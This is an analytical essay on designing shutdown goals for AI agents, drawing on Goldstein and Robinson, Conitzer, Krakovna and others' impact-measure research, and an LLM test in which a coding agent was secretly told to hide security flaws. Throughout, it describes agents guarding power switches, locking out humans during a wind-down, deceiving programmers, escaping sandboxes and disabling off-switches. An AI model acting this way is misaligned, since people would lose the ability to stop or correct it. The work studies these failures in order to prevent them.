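If the shutdown goal U_S gives every outcome a score of 5, all actions, including doing nothing, have the same expected utility. The rule "take the action with the highest expected utility" then fails to select any action, and Arbital's article rejects this goal for that reason. The agent's internal systems would keep running, and the resulting behaviour might well be coherent and harmful. For example, an agent that settles ties by taking the first plan on its list could continue whatever it was doing before the shutdown button was pressed. A shutdown goal therefore has to score harmless behaviour above all other behaviour.

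### Making sure of staying off

Suppose instead that U_S is 1 if the agent stays off and 0 if it does not. Its expected utility is then the probability of staying off. In a made-up example, switching off at once gives a 99% chance of staying off, because somebody may restart the agent later. Spending a week building a machine to guard the power switch raises the chance to 99.99%. The agent builds the guard, since U_S gives no weight to the resources the guard uses or the people it harms. Arbital's article describes the extreme case, in which the original agent switches off but leaves behind a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to rule out any remote chance of reactivation.

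Goldstein and Robinson call this kind of behaviour *entrenchment* and trace it to three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility, it never gives a possible event a probability of exactly zero, and it gets utility only from reaching its goal. An AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips, and which is 99.999% sure it has made them, can still raise its expected utility a little by making more, because no amount of checking can make it certain.

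They argue that shutdown is less open to this than other goals. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking, so any entrenchment has to come before the attempt. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because, as Descartes argued, whatever is thinking can be certain that it exists. They also consider an AI that fears a failed attempt and disempowers humanity first, so that nobody can stop it from trying again. They answer that a takeover is the riskier plan, because people might block it, and people who noticed it could always let the AI shut down.

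All of this concerns getting the agent to the off state, whereas the guard machine is meant to keep it there. Goldstein and Robinson see a similar danger in temporary shutdown, since an AI that expects to wake up might set up cyber defences to stop anyone from permanently disabling it while it is off. They think an AI that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to do this. Readers who commented on their 2023 draft disagreed. One suggested that such an AI might permanently disempower humanity before shutting down, and another that it might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to repair or restart it. The readers are right about an idealised maximiser, because any chance of a restart lowers its score. The argument that a takeover is too risky still has some force for an agent that people could realistically stop.

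Designers could try to cap the reward for certainty. A reader of Arbital's article proposed writing a routine that switches off the power and giving the agent the goal of being more than 99.999% likely to run it. Certainty beyond that adds no reward. The reader noted that an AI might get around this by copying itself. The cap also brings back the problem of equal scores, because all outcomes above the threshold tie, whatever else happens in them.

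Giving the shutdown goal a deadline looks more promising. Goldstein and Robinson note that goals tied to a date may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, although an AI that is unsure of the time could still hedge. A goal such as "be off at six o'clock this evening" removes the reward for guarding against a restart next year, but it does not affect how the agent gets itself switched off.

### The button and the off state

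Designers who train an agent, instead of writing its utility function by hand, need an event to reward, and the obvious choice is a press of the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a button in the training environment and giving a large reward for each press. They warn that the AI may learn to value the press itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that pressing it doesn't cause a shutdown.

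Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that an AI still running after pressing its button might gather resources to make sure that the press had registered, or press the button many times. A signal can also fail to match the event it stands for when nothing is trying to cause a mismatch. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test on a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and its tools. In all three trials, when a user interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as aborted, but the command kept running and finished its work. A goal based on the harness's report would have counted all three as successful stops.

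The alternative is to reward the off state, whatever brings it about. Conitzer's counterexample is an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world, and Goldstein and Robinson mention one that uses a bomb to destroy itself and a large part of the population. Conitzer suggests joining the two goals, so that the AI aims to press the button and thereby shut itself down. This is the best of the simple wordings, since neither pressing a disconnected button nor setting off a bomb would satisfy it. But it restricts only the last step, so an agent could spend a month building guards, then press the button, shut down as a result and still receive full reward.

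An AI's goal of shutting itself down also leaves open what counts as "itself". Goldstein and Robinson warn that if an AI regards all of its copies and similar versions as itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they are all off. If it defines itself too narrowly, the copies keep running. In comments on their draft, the writer Gwern raised this problem for an agent made up of many separate calls to a language model. Shutting "it" down could mean ending one call, stopping every processor that runs the model or erasing all copies of its weights, and the agent may also have trained a new model. One of the paper's authors replied that, for some agents, shutdown could mean that the agent stops adding entries to its stored memory. Gwern answered that the same text could sit in a computer's working memory while the agent carried on. The 2015 paper's condition on subagents has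 the same problem, because someone has to decide which of the programs an agent has touched must stop with it.

### Being off quickly

A penalty for every hour of running would deter the agent from building the guard machine. In the hypothetical case above, a week of building raises the score by 0.0099. If each hour of running lowers the score by 0.001, the 168 hours lower it by 0.168, so the agent switches itself off at once.

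But lowering a beam also takes time. Ten minutes of careful lowering reduces U_S by about 0.0002 and adds nothing to it, so the agent lets the beam fall. Making the hourly penalty smaller doesn't help, because any penalty is larger than a gain of zero. The designers have to add a separate penalty for a dropped beam, and another for each other hazard they can think of.

Stopping quickly can cause harm even in very simple machines. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that an escalator's red button takes effect immediately, so someone who presses it without good cause can injure the riders. Suddenly stopping a software agent may also trigger another task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes one that begins when a regular signal is lost, so someone has to disable it before stopping the agent. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over first. An agent whose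 goal is to be switched off as quickly as possible would skip both steps.

### The case for an AI that seeks shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson know about several of these failures but still think shutdown is a comparatively safe goal, because an AI could reach it without much power. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips can always use more resources, but they argue that one that wants to shut down will just press its off-button if it has access to it.

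To get useful work out of such an AI, they put barriers between it and the button, a setup they call an "unfriendly environment". The button might sit in a safe with a cryptographic lock, which people open once the AI has done its tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe itself and shuts down, so the goal works as a tripwire for a dangerous capability. Their other examples are a shutdown protocol on a website, which the AI finds if it learns to go online, and a button outside a locked room.

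An AI that could shut down whenever it liked would do no work, so its owners have to make shutdown harder. This weakens the argument that shutdown is a safe goal because it is easy to achieve, since the AI may then find it easier to alarm people into pressing the button. One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft remarked that killing thousands of people would certainly get the AI shut down, and another saw no reason why it would only threaten to do harm.

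Goldstein and Robinson regard this as a problem of building the environment correctly. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, people can shut it down and give the next version less to gain from misbehaving. They also suggest deterring misbehavior with a "slow shutdown", in which people reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off and cannot speed up the rest of the process. This approach works for mistakes that people survive and learn from, but it is much less reassuring if the AI's first attempt to provoke people into shutting it down is a catastrophe.

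### Conitzer's nested sandboxes

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a similar design. His AI's primary goal is to shut down, and it pursues its secondary goal, a useful task, only if it cannot. He wants a sufficiently powerful AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. A graceful shutdown would not involve blowing up the world or releasing other powerful AIs to confirm that the first one is off. He wants the shutdown to be quick because an AI that delayed shutting down might make large changes in the meantime, either to improve its chances or to prepare backup plans.

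Designers can try to specify in the objective that the AI should shut down gracefully and quickly, but Conitzer says that this faces the usual difficulty of specifying anything precisely to an AI. He hopes research on AIs that change their environment as little as possible will help. He adds that an AI may not pursue its stated objective straightforwardly. For example, a language model that learned in earlier training to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it has finished the secondary task, even if it was told to be quick.

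His other method is to arrange the AI's surroundings so that the graceful route is also the easiest. He imagines two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which is deliberately weak, so that any capability that would worry its designers is enough to break out. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits just outside it. The designers make the outer sandbox as difficult and slow to escape as they can. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can supply puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

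Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this design would never create a dangerous AI, and he describes its assumptions as strong. For every dangerous set of capabilities:

1. Some lower set must be enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People must try out an AI with capabilities in between before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI must immediately break out and press the button.
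4. People must then stop building stronger AIs.

The third assumption, that the AI pursues the right objective in the right way, covers the shutdown goal. The sandboxes therefore make a graceful shutdown easy but don't define it. This helps with an agent that takes the easiest route to its goal, but an agent that values staying off permanently would still have a reason to break out of the outer sandbox before pressing any button.

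The design also suits an AI that answers questions from inside a computer, where pressing a virtual button leaves no load hanging in the air. Stopping gracefully and stopping quickly hardly conflict there. On a building site, a graceful stop may be slower, so an objective that includes both must specify the trade-off between them.

### What carries over to an indifferent agent

An AI that seeks shutdown wants it from the start, whereas an agent with utility indifference pursues it only after the shutdown button is pressed. The objection about provoking people therefore applies only partly to an indifferent agent. Such an agent gains nothing just by making a press more likely, but it may still arrange for a press to follow bad news. The tripwire does not work for an indifferent agent, because an agent of this kind that learns to hack has no reason to use that skill to turn itself off.

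After a press, however, the agent acts on U_S alone, so every faulty wording above would mislead it just as it would mislead an AI that had sought shutdown all along. The timing may make things worse. An AI that wants shutdown from its first day in a sandbox is likely to reveal a bad wording early, while it is still weak, but an indifferent agent may first pursue U_S after years of work, when it has machinery, money and subagents. Designers can reduce this risk by pressing the button often during development, though a weak agent's good behaviour in those tests is little evidence of which options a stronger one would find.

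Conitzer's easy exit would be useful here too. If a simple, reliable power-off routine is always available, an agent that has just received the shutdown signal has less reason to look for another way to shut down. Under ordinary utility indifference, however, the agent will not accept any loss under its normal goal, U_N, to keep that routine working. Causal indifference gives it a reason to maintain the routine, but a bad shutdown goal, U_S, then also affects its behaviour before the button is pressed. If U_S rewards certainty of staying off, the agent may start building the guard machine while it is still doing its normal job.

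Goldstein and Robinson prefer their own approach partly because they think rewarding an AI for shutting down would be considerably easier than training it to weight its goals exactly as utility indifference requires. They may be right, but this advantage is in how the AI comes to want shutdown. Either kind of agent needs a U_S that it can pursue without doing harm.

### Resistance during a long wind-down

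An agent that takes hours to shut down, unlike one that halts instantly, can have a reason to stop people from interrupting the process. Suppose people press the button at noon and the agent expects to finish making the site safe at four. At one o'clock they see it pumping a chemical tank into a river, because U_S penalizes full tanks but not polluted rivers, and they decide to cut the power. Say the agent expects a score of 100 under U_S if it finishes and 20 if they stop it now. It locks the control room to keep them from cutting the power, because doing so would reduce its score only to 99.

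This is the original shutdown problem again, with U_S in place of U_N. The correction term, f, cannot help, because it adds the same amount whether or not the agent locks the door. Soares and colleagues explain that, in general, an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different utility function has reason to prevent the change, and may deceive them to do so. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist the removal of that goal. Neither paper applies this to a wind-down of several hours, so the argument here is an inference from their results.

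How much the agent resists depends on what people try to do. If U_S rewards only being off soon, the agent has no reason to resist a power cut at one o'clock, which would turn it off three hours early. It resists a power cut only if U_S also rewards finishing the work safely, and the more weight the designers give to careful finishing, the stronger its reason to keep people away from the switch. If people try to correct U_S, both kinds of agent have a reason to resist, because a corrected agent would pursue a different goal.

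Formal definitions of shutdown can miss this interval. Carey and Everitt study a single shutdown instruction, partly because a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. That reason does not apply between noon and four, while the system is still running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* requires only that an agent eventually shut down, and acknowledges that an agent meeting this definition can resist temporarily. An agent that locked the control room, emptied the tank into the river and then switched itself off on schedule would meet the definition.

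In his criticism of shutdown arguments, Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, and that an agent should revise its beliefs when it receives one. This can help if the agent's mistake is in its beliefs, but not if it is in its goal. If U_S penalises poisoned water and the agent has failed to notice the river, people's alarm at one o'clock could lead it to look again and stop pumping. But if U_S gives no weight to the river, the agent learns nothing from the alarm that affects its score.

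### Adding a second, immediate stop

The natural remedy is to fit two buttons. The *wind-down button* switches the agent from U_N to U_S, as before. The *halt button* switches it from U_S to a new goal, U_H, which rewards stopping at once. To keep the agent from guarding the halt button, the designers can use the same correction again. If b is what the agent does during the wind-down, they add this amount to U_H:

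g(b) = E[U_S | no halt; b] − E[U_H | halt; b]

The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the halt button, by the reasoning that Soares and colleagues applied to one button. It no longer has a reason to lock the control room, which would lower its score by 1. If the halt is immediate, no further buttons are needed, because an agent that stops at once has no time to resist anything.

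But the correction has the same known flaws when it is applied to the wind-down. The agent plans as if nobody will press the halt button. Suppose it has to take down a wall. It scores 99 under U_S if it keeps the props in place until the end and 100 if it removes them early. With the props removed early, a halt halfway through would let the wall fall on the street, which scores −1000 under U_H. The agent removes them early anyway. It may also arrange to be halted whenever the wind-down goes badly, just as an agent with one button may arrange for the button to be pressed after an unlucky coin toss.

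Causal indifference would correct the choice about the props, because U_H would then count during the wind-down. Removing them early would be worth 100 − 1000 = −900, while keeping them, with a score of 0 after a halt, would be worth 99. This works only if U_H penalises a falling wall and does not merely reward being off. If U_H rewards the agent for catching the wall after the halt signal, the halt takes time and becomes another wind-down, which needs its own halt button.

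A physical power switch does not rely on the agent's obedience. Carey and Everitt's model allows for a command that overrides the agent's decision, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. The agent could still keep people from reaching the plug, so it would also have to be indifferent to whether they pull it. Reducing the agent's computing power during the wind-down, similar to Goldstein and Robinson's slow shutdown, would limit its ability to interfere, but the crane may need some of that computing power to hold its load.

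A halt button is still worth having because it lets people choose a dropped load over a poisoned river when they see the wind-down going wrong, a choice that a single button doesn't give them. How much harm the halt does depends on the state of the site when they press it, so the wind-down has to be safe to interrupt at every stage. Designers could write this into U_S by requiring each step of the wind-down to meet Carey and Everitt's condition of caution, that stopping causes no expected loss as measured by the human's utility function.

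## Can a safe wind-down be defined as the one that changes the world least?

Defining a safe wind-down as the one that changes the world least works only if designers measure change against a baseline that is itself safe. The obvious baseline is a world in which the agent halts instantly. Halting instantly then counts as the perfect shutdown because it changes nothing relative to that baseline, even if it drops a steel beam on a road. Other baselines can lead to a better result in this case, but they may also give the agent a reason to obstruct other people's work or pull down a sound building.

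The proposal is attractive because it would spare designers from listing hazards one by one. Arbital's article on shutdown utility functions describes the shutdown goal as a special case of *low impact*, which means doing a job with as few side effects as possible. Arbital's *Low impact* argues that judging which changes are bad is complicated because it depends on what people value, but "change less" may be a simpler idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. A dropped beam, a polluted river and a machine that guards the power switch are all large changes, so a single penalty on large changes might deter the agent from all of them, and from hazards that nobody foresaw.

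### A penalty for change and a charge for time

One way to write such a shutdown goal is:

U_S = −d(s, b) − c × t

Here s is the state of the world at a fixed time after the button press, say a week later. The delay matters because a beam may still be falling when the agent switches off. The *baseline*, b, is the state the designers compare s with. The distance, d, is zero if the two states are the same and grows as they differ more. The last term penalizes the agent by c for each of the t hours it runs before first switching off.

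The distance term follows existing proposals. Arbital defines impact as the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of a fixed policy that amounts to doing nothing. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the general form as a task reward minus λ times the distance from a baseline, where λ sets how much reward the designers will give up for a smaller impact.

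Neither work includes a penalty for running time, but a shutdown goal needs one, because otherwise an agent that disturbed nothing could keep running forever. The penalty covers only the hours before the agent first switches off. If it also covered hours after a restart, the agent would have a reason to prevent people from restarting it.

A shutdown goal avoids one difficulty of ordinary impact penalties. When an agent has a task, designers must set λ low enough for the agent to do something useful but high enough to prevent serious side effects. After a press, there is no task reward to balance against the penalty, so designers only have to set c relative to d. But this also means the goal gives the agent no reason to depart from the baseline.

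### One crane, three baselines

In an invented example, an agent has built twenty walls and is holding a load over a road with a crane that needs constant control. If the agent halts, the load falls, breaks and cracks the road. The agent could instead spend ten minutes returning the load to the stack on the ground that it came from. It could also spend three days taking down the walls and sending the load back to the supplier, or hold the load in the air all week.

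Suppose the distance counts differences in 23 things: where the load is, whether it is intact, whether the road is intact, and whether each of the twenty walls is standing. Each hour of running adds 0.1 to the penalty, and nobody else touches the site that week. The table gives the total penalty for each plan, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

| Plan | Baseline: the world at the press | Baseline: the world if the agent halted now | Baseline: the world if it had never acted |
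|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Lower the load (10 minutes) | 1.02 | 3.02 | 21.02 |
| Dismantle the site (72 hours) | 28.2 | 30.2 | 7.2 |
| Hold the load all week (168 hours) | 16.8 | 19.8 | 37.8 |

If change is measured against the state of the world when the shutdown button is pressed, the best plan is to lower the load. This changes only the load's position, whereas dropping it also breaks the load and the road. The penalty for time is necessary because holding the load in the air changes nothing and would otherwise score best. Any penalty between about 0.006 and 12 per hour makes lowering the load the best plan, so the designers have plenty of room for error.

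This baseline causes trouble because the rest of the world keeps changing. Suppose another crew is due to put up ten walls next door during the week. Each wall would count as a difference from the state of the world at the moment of the press. If the agent could keep the crew out by spending an hour blocking the gate, it would lose 1.1 to avoid a penalty of 10. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this behaviour *interference*. Arbital describes an extreme version, in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to its expected state.

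If change is measured against a world in which the agent never acted, the best plan is to demolish the site. The agent takes down twenty structurally sound walls because none of them would exist without it. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing changes made long ago may do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, if the walls belonged to finished flats, people might be living there.

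A higher time penalty would protect the walls, but this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that needs three days to dismantle the site would lower the load instead once the penalty exceeds about 0.29 an hour. An agent that needs only three hours would still dismantle the site at any penalty below about 7.4 an hour.

### Why no wind-down can beat a halt

If the baseline is the world in which the agent halts now, then halting now produces exactly that world. The distance and running time are both zero, so U_S is zero. Distances and running times cannot be negative, so no other plan can score above zero, and any plan that takes time scores below zero. This holds for every distance measure and every positive penalty on running time, provided that the designers compare the two worlds under the same chance events, such as weather and traffic.

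Excavators that run on the agent's software make this worse. They keep digging after the agent halts, so their digging is part of the baseline and sending them a stop command counts as an impact. Arbital credits Armstrong with a related case, in which two AI systems would each take over the whole task if the other stopped. Each calculates that halting would make almost no difference, and therefore that its own work has almost no impact.

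Researchers on impact measures know that doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing for one step as having the same effect as being switched off for that step. They describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. While the agent has a destination to reach, its task reward gives it a reason to stay on the road. After the shutdown button is pressed, it has no destination, and crashing carries no penalty.

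Lindner and colleagues make the same point about highway driving and extend it to any task that needs continuous control. They note that even a baseline in which the agent never acts is unsafe if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Naiff and Goel add that using a future of inaction as the baseline seems to cause harm whenever sudden interruption does.

The usual suggestion is to replace inaction with a safer default. Krakovna and colleagues propose following the road as the car's default, but say such defaults are hard to define without reference to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe, but say this can take a long time and is not always feasible. They treat safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

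For a shutdown goal, this remedy is circular. A safe default for the crane would be something like "set the load down on clear ground, then switch off", which is already a wind-down. The designers would therefore have to write the safe stopping procedure themselves, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. The penalty could still help by keeping the agent close to the default when circumstances forced it to improvise.

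### A baseline from just before the lift

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise that suits the crane better. The agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. This gives the agent a reason to undo its own recent, temporary changes but not its older work. Their example, from earlier research, is a robot that opens the front door on its way to buy groceries and should close it before leaving.

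For shutdown, the baseline would be the world in which the agent had halted just before it picked up this load. In that world the load is on its stack, the road is whole, the twenty walls are standing and the crew next door keeps building. Measured against this baseline, lowering the load has a penalty of 0.02, halting 3, holding the load 17.8 and dismantling the site 28.2. The agent also has no reason to block the gate, because the baseline includes the neighbours' walls.

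This is the best of the four baselines for the crane, but someone has to decide how far back to go. The right moment seems to be the last one at which the agent could have halted without harm, and finding it requires knowing which halts are harmful. For a car on a highway, that moment may have been an hour ago in the driveway, so the agent would drive home when it should pull over. This baseline can also make the agent undo a step that would be safer to finish. If the agent is halfway through pouring a concrete floor, the baseline contains no concrete, so the agent scrapes out what it has poured.

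### Relative reachability

Counting differences gives every difference the same weight. If a pedestrian were under the load, halting would kill them, which would add 1 to the penalty for halting and bring it to 4. If lowering the load meant moving four parked bicycles, the penalty for lowering, measured against the world at the moment of the press, would rise to 5.02. The agent would therefore halt and drop the load on the pedestrian. Naiff and Goel give a larger example, in which an AI may calculate that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth is a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass.

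*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures lost possibilities instead. It rests on a quantity R(x; y), which describes how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever getting there. A discounted version multiplies by a number slightly below 1 for each step along the way, so that distant states count as less reachable. The penalty then takes four steps:

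1. For every possible state of the world, calculate how reachable it is from the baseline.
2. Calculate how reachable it is from the actual state.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, replacing negative results with zero so that only losses count.
4. Average over all states.

As a formula, with |S| for the number of possible states:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the site has only four possible states: the load whole and hanging, whole on the ground, broken on the road, or broken and cleared away. A work crew could reach all four from either state in which the load is whole, but only the last two from the state in which it lies broken on the road, because it can't be made whole again. Compared with the state at the moment of the button press, dropping the load makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Lowering or holding the load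 makes none unreachable, but any positive penalty for time makes ten minutes of lowering better than a week of holding.

With the press as its baseline, relative reachability gives a better reason to lower the load than the simple count did. It gives no reason to do so when the baseline is the result of halting, a broken load on the road. Lowering the load keeps reachable every state that halting does, plus two more, but only losses count, so both plans have a penalty of zero. The time penalty then breaks the tie, and the agent drops the load.

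Relative reachability also does not specify which losses matter. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people often value access to some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. For a wind-down, the weights would have to make keeping a pedestrian alive count for more than keeping a beam intact.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed, replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not actually pursuing. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the score the agent could achieve if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q_i(s, ∅) is the score it could achieve if it first did nothing for a step. The penalty is the total change:

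Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent's overall reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, usually after dividing the penalty by a scaling factor. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage the agent from gathering power or resources that would help with almost any goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The success with random goals is encouraging for shutdown, since the designers may not know which goals matter.

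However, counting gains is a disadvantage in a wind-down. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: using the load in the building, reopening the road by evening and keeping the site office dry. Lowering the load allows each goal to score 1, but halting breaks the load and cracks the road, which reduces the first two scores to 0. If halting is the baseline, lowering the load has a penalty of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because it preserves two things that halting would have destroyed.

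Dividing the penalty by a scaling factor can make this worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes one natural choice of factor, the sum of the scores the agent could reach on each goal after doing nothing. In the example this sum is 1, so the penalty remains 2. If the falling load would also burst a water main and cut the score for a dry office to 0.1, the sum falls to 0.1 and the penalty for lowering the load rises to 2.9/0.1 = 29. The penalty for preventing damage therefore grows with the damage a halt would do. Arbital warns against any term in a utility function that divides by something that can get close to zero.

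### Whose options count?

In their published form, both relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*. They are a poor fit for shutdown because an agent that has switched off can do nothing, whether it left the load on the road or on its stack. A designer would instead have to measure what people, such as a work crew, could still do after the shutdown, as in the examples above.

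An off-switch experiment by Krakovna and colleagues shows that an agent penalised for changing the world may still disable its off switch. The switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With a baseline in which the agent did nothing from the start, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses, but not under those that also penalised gains. With the starting state as the baseline, no version led the agent to disable the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible. The result also depended on the kind of interruption, since it did not hold in another environment where an interrupted agent got stuck instead of being removed.

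Both versions therefore have a drawback for a designer who wants a wind-down. Penalising only losses lets the agent save the load without a penalty, but in that experiment it also led the agent to disable its off-switch. When gains were penalised as well, the agent left the switch alone, but this version counts saving the load as an impact. The choice matters during a long wind-down, when people may need a working halt button. Measuring the crew's options instead of the agent's might avoid the conflict, because switching off the agent removes few of the crew's options once it has made the site safe, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

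Subagents are another problem for indexical measures. Naiff and Goel report earlier work showing that if a measure is meant to stop the agent from increasing its own abilities, the agent can get around it by building a subagent that has those abilities. Measures that stop the agent from reducing its abilities do not have this loophole.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In their other experiments, Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and distance measures in gridworlds designed to reveal specific kinds of bad behaviour. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each setting and scaled its results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. For each combination they used the penalty weight that gave the best performance, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

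In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal equally quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. This is the same behaviour as blocking the neighbours' gate. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone.

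In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, so in the baseline the vase breaks. With this baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Every version that penalised gains as well as losses also produced offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided it when it penalised only losses, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so there was no penalty to offset.

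The *stepwise inaction baseline* prevented offsetting in all versions. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that will break two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, Krakovna and colleagues project forward from both the action and doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on, and compare the results.

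Relative reachability and attainable utility, each paired with the stepwise baseline, were among the best combinations overall. But when the shutdown button is pressed, this baseline is the world in which the agent halts immediately, so no wind-down can score better than an instant halt. This problem would not have shown up in the gridworlds, because in all of them the agent had a task and could stand still without causing an accident.

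The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting, which is much of what a wind-down involves. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens a front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and forward projection, the robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. Similarly, a crane that has lifted a load has no reason to lower it safely.

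Lindner and colleagues suggest separating changes that were only a means to an end, like the open door, from the results of a completed task, like the rescued vase. An agent should undo the first kind and leave the second alone. This would describe a wind-down well if the task were complete, but people often press a shutdown button halfway through. A half-built wall is then both a step toward the building and the only result so far, so the distinction can't be used to decide whether to take it down.

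One alternative is to allow all offsetting and reward the agent for every moment in which its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because shutdown would end the reward. They conclude that offsetting needs a new kind of baseline.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for keeping later tasks possible, without giving it an incentive to interfere with other people's changes. This fits shutdown fairly well, since a site manager could name later tasks such as resuming the work, reopening the road or handing the site to another contractor. The result would depend on which tasks the designers included, and the paper proposes learning them from human feedback.

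### Nayebi's low-impact term

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi uses a form of AUP as one part of a larger design. The agent has five utility functions, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these functions, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure.

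The low-impact term, U₄, compares what the agent expects after its action with what it expects after doing nothing for one step. With k auxiliary goals u₁ to u_k, each scored between 0 and 1, it is:

U₄ = −(1/k) × Σ_i |E[u_i | do nothing] − E[u_i | action]|

The agent uses expected values because it may not know the true state of the world. To outweigh the task, U₄ must have more than 2B/|c_min| times its weight, where B is the largest absolute value the task's utility can take and |c_min| is in effect the smallest penalty U₄ gives to an action with any impact. If B is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, U₄ needs more than twenty times the weight of the task.

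The term limits what the agent does before shutdown, not how it shuts down. In this model, the agent stays off once it is shut down and the rest of the world continues, so there is no wind-down to score. U₄ could help indirectly by making the agent reluctant to lift a load it could not safely release. That would require an auxiliary goal that reflected the danger, and the proofs do not require any particular auxiliary goal.

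Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for this agent is to wait for human approval, leave the off-switch working, tell the truth and have no impact as measured by U₄. He also proves that people end up no worse off on average, but only by adding Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. The design therefore assumes that halting is harmless on average and does not explain how to make it so.

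The multi-round version assumes caution only in the starting state. A crane that is empty at the start of the day can satisfy this assumption and still be holding a load over a road at noon. To cover later moments, Nayebi assumes that the expected task utility is never negative as long as the agent has not acted without approval, lied or had an impact. The guarantee is also useful only if the lowest such utility is at least as large as the most a single step could yield, which is a demanding condition for a building site.

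### Tests with language-model agents

Overman and Bayati adapted AUP's penalty to large language model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty for an action is how much the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default. The system raises the penalty's weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a harmless one, to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target.

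The system was tested on 300 software-repair problems. A coding agent wrote three repairs for each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The default was the most basic repair, which never contained a planted flaw. Always using the thorough repair solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a flaw in 55.0% of cases. With a 5% target for flaws, the system let through 5.0% and solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for the default alone.

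These results show that a penalty of this kind can restrain a capable agent when designers have a harmless default. The mathematical guarantee also requires one, because with a large enough weight the agent always chooses the default, which Overman and Bayati assume causes no harm. If the default for a loaded crane were an instant halt, raising the weight would make the agent drop the load more reliably. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a default is hard to find in some domains, and that controlling an average rate of harm is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

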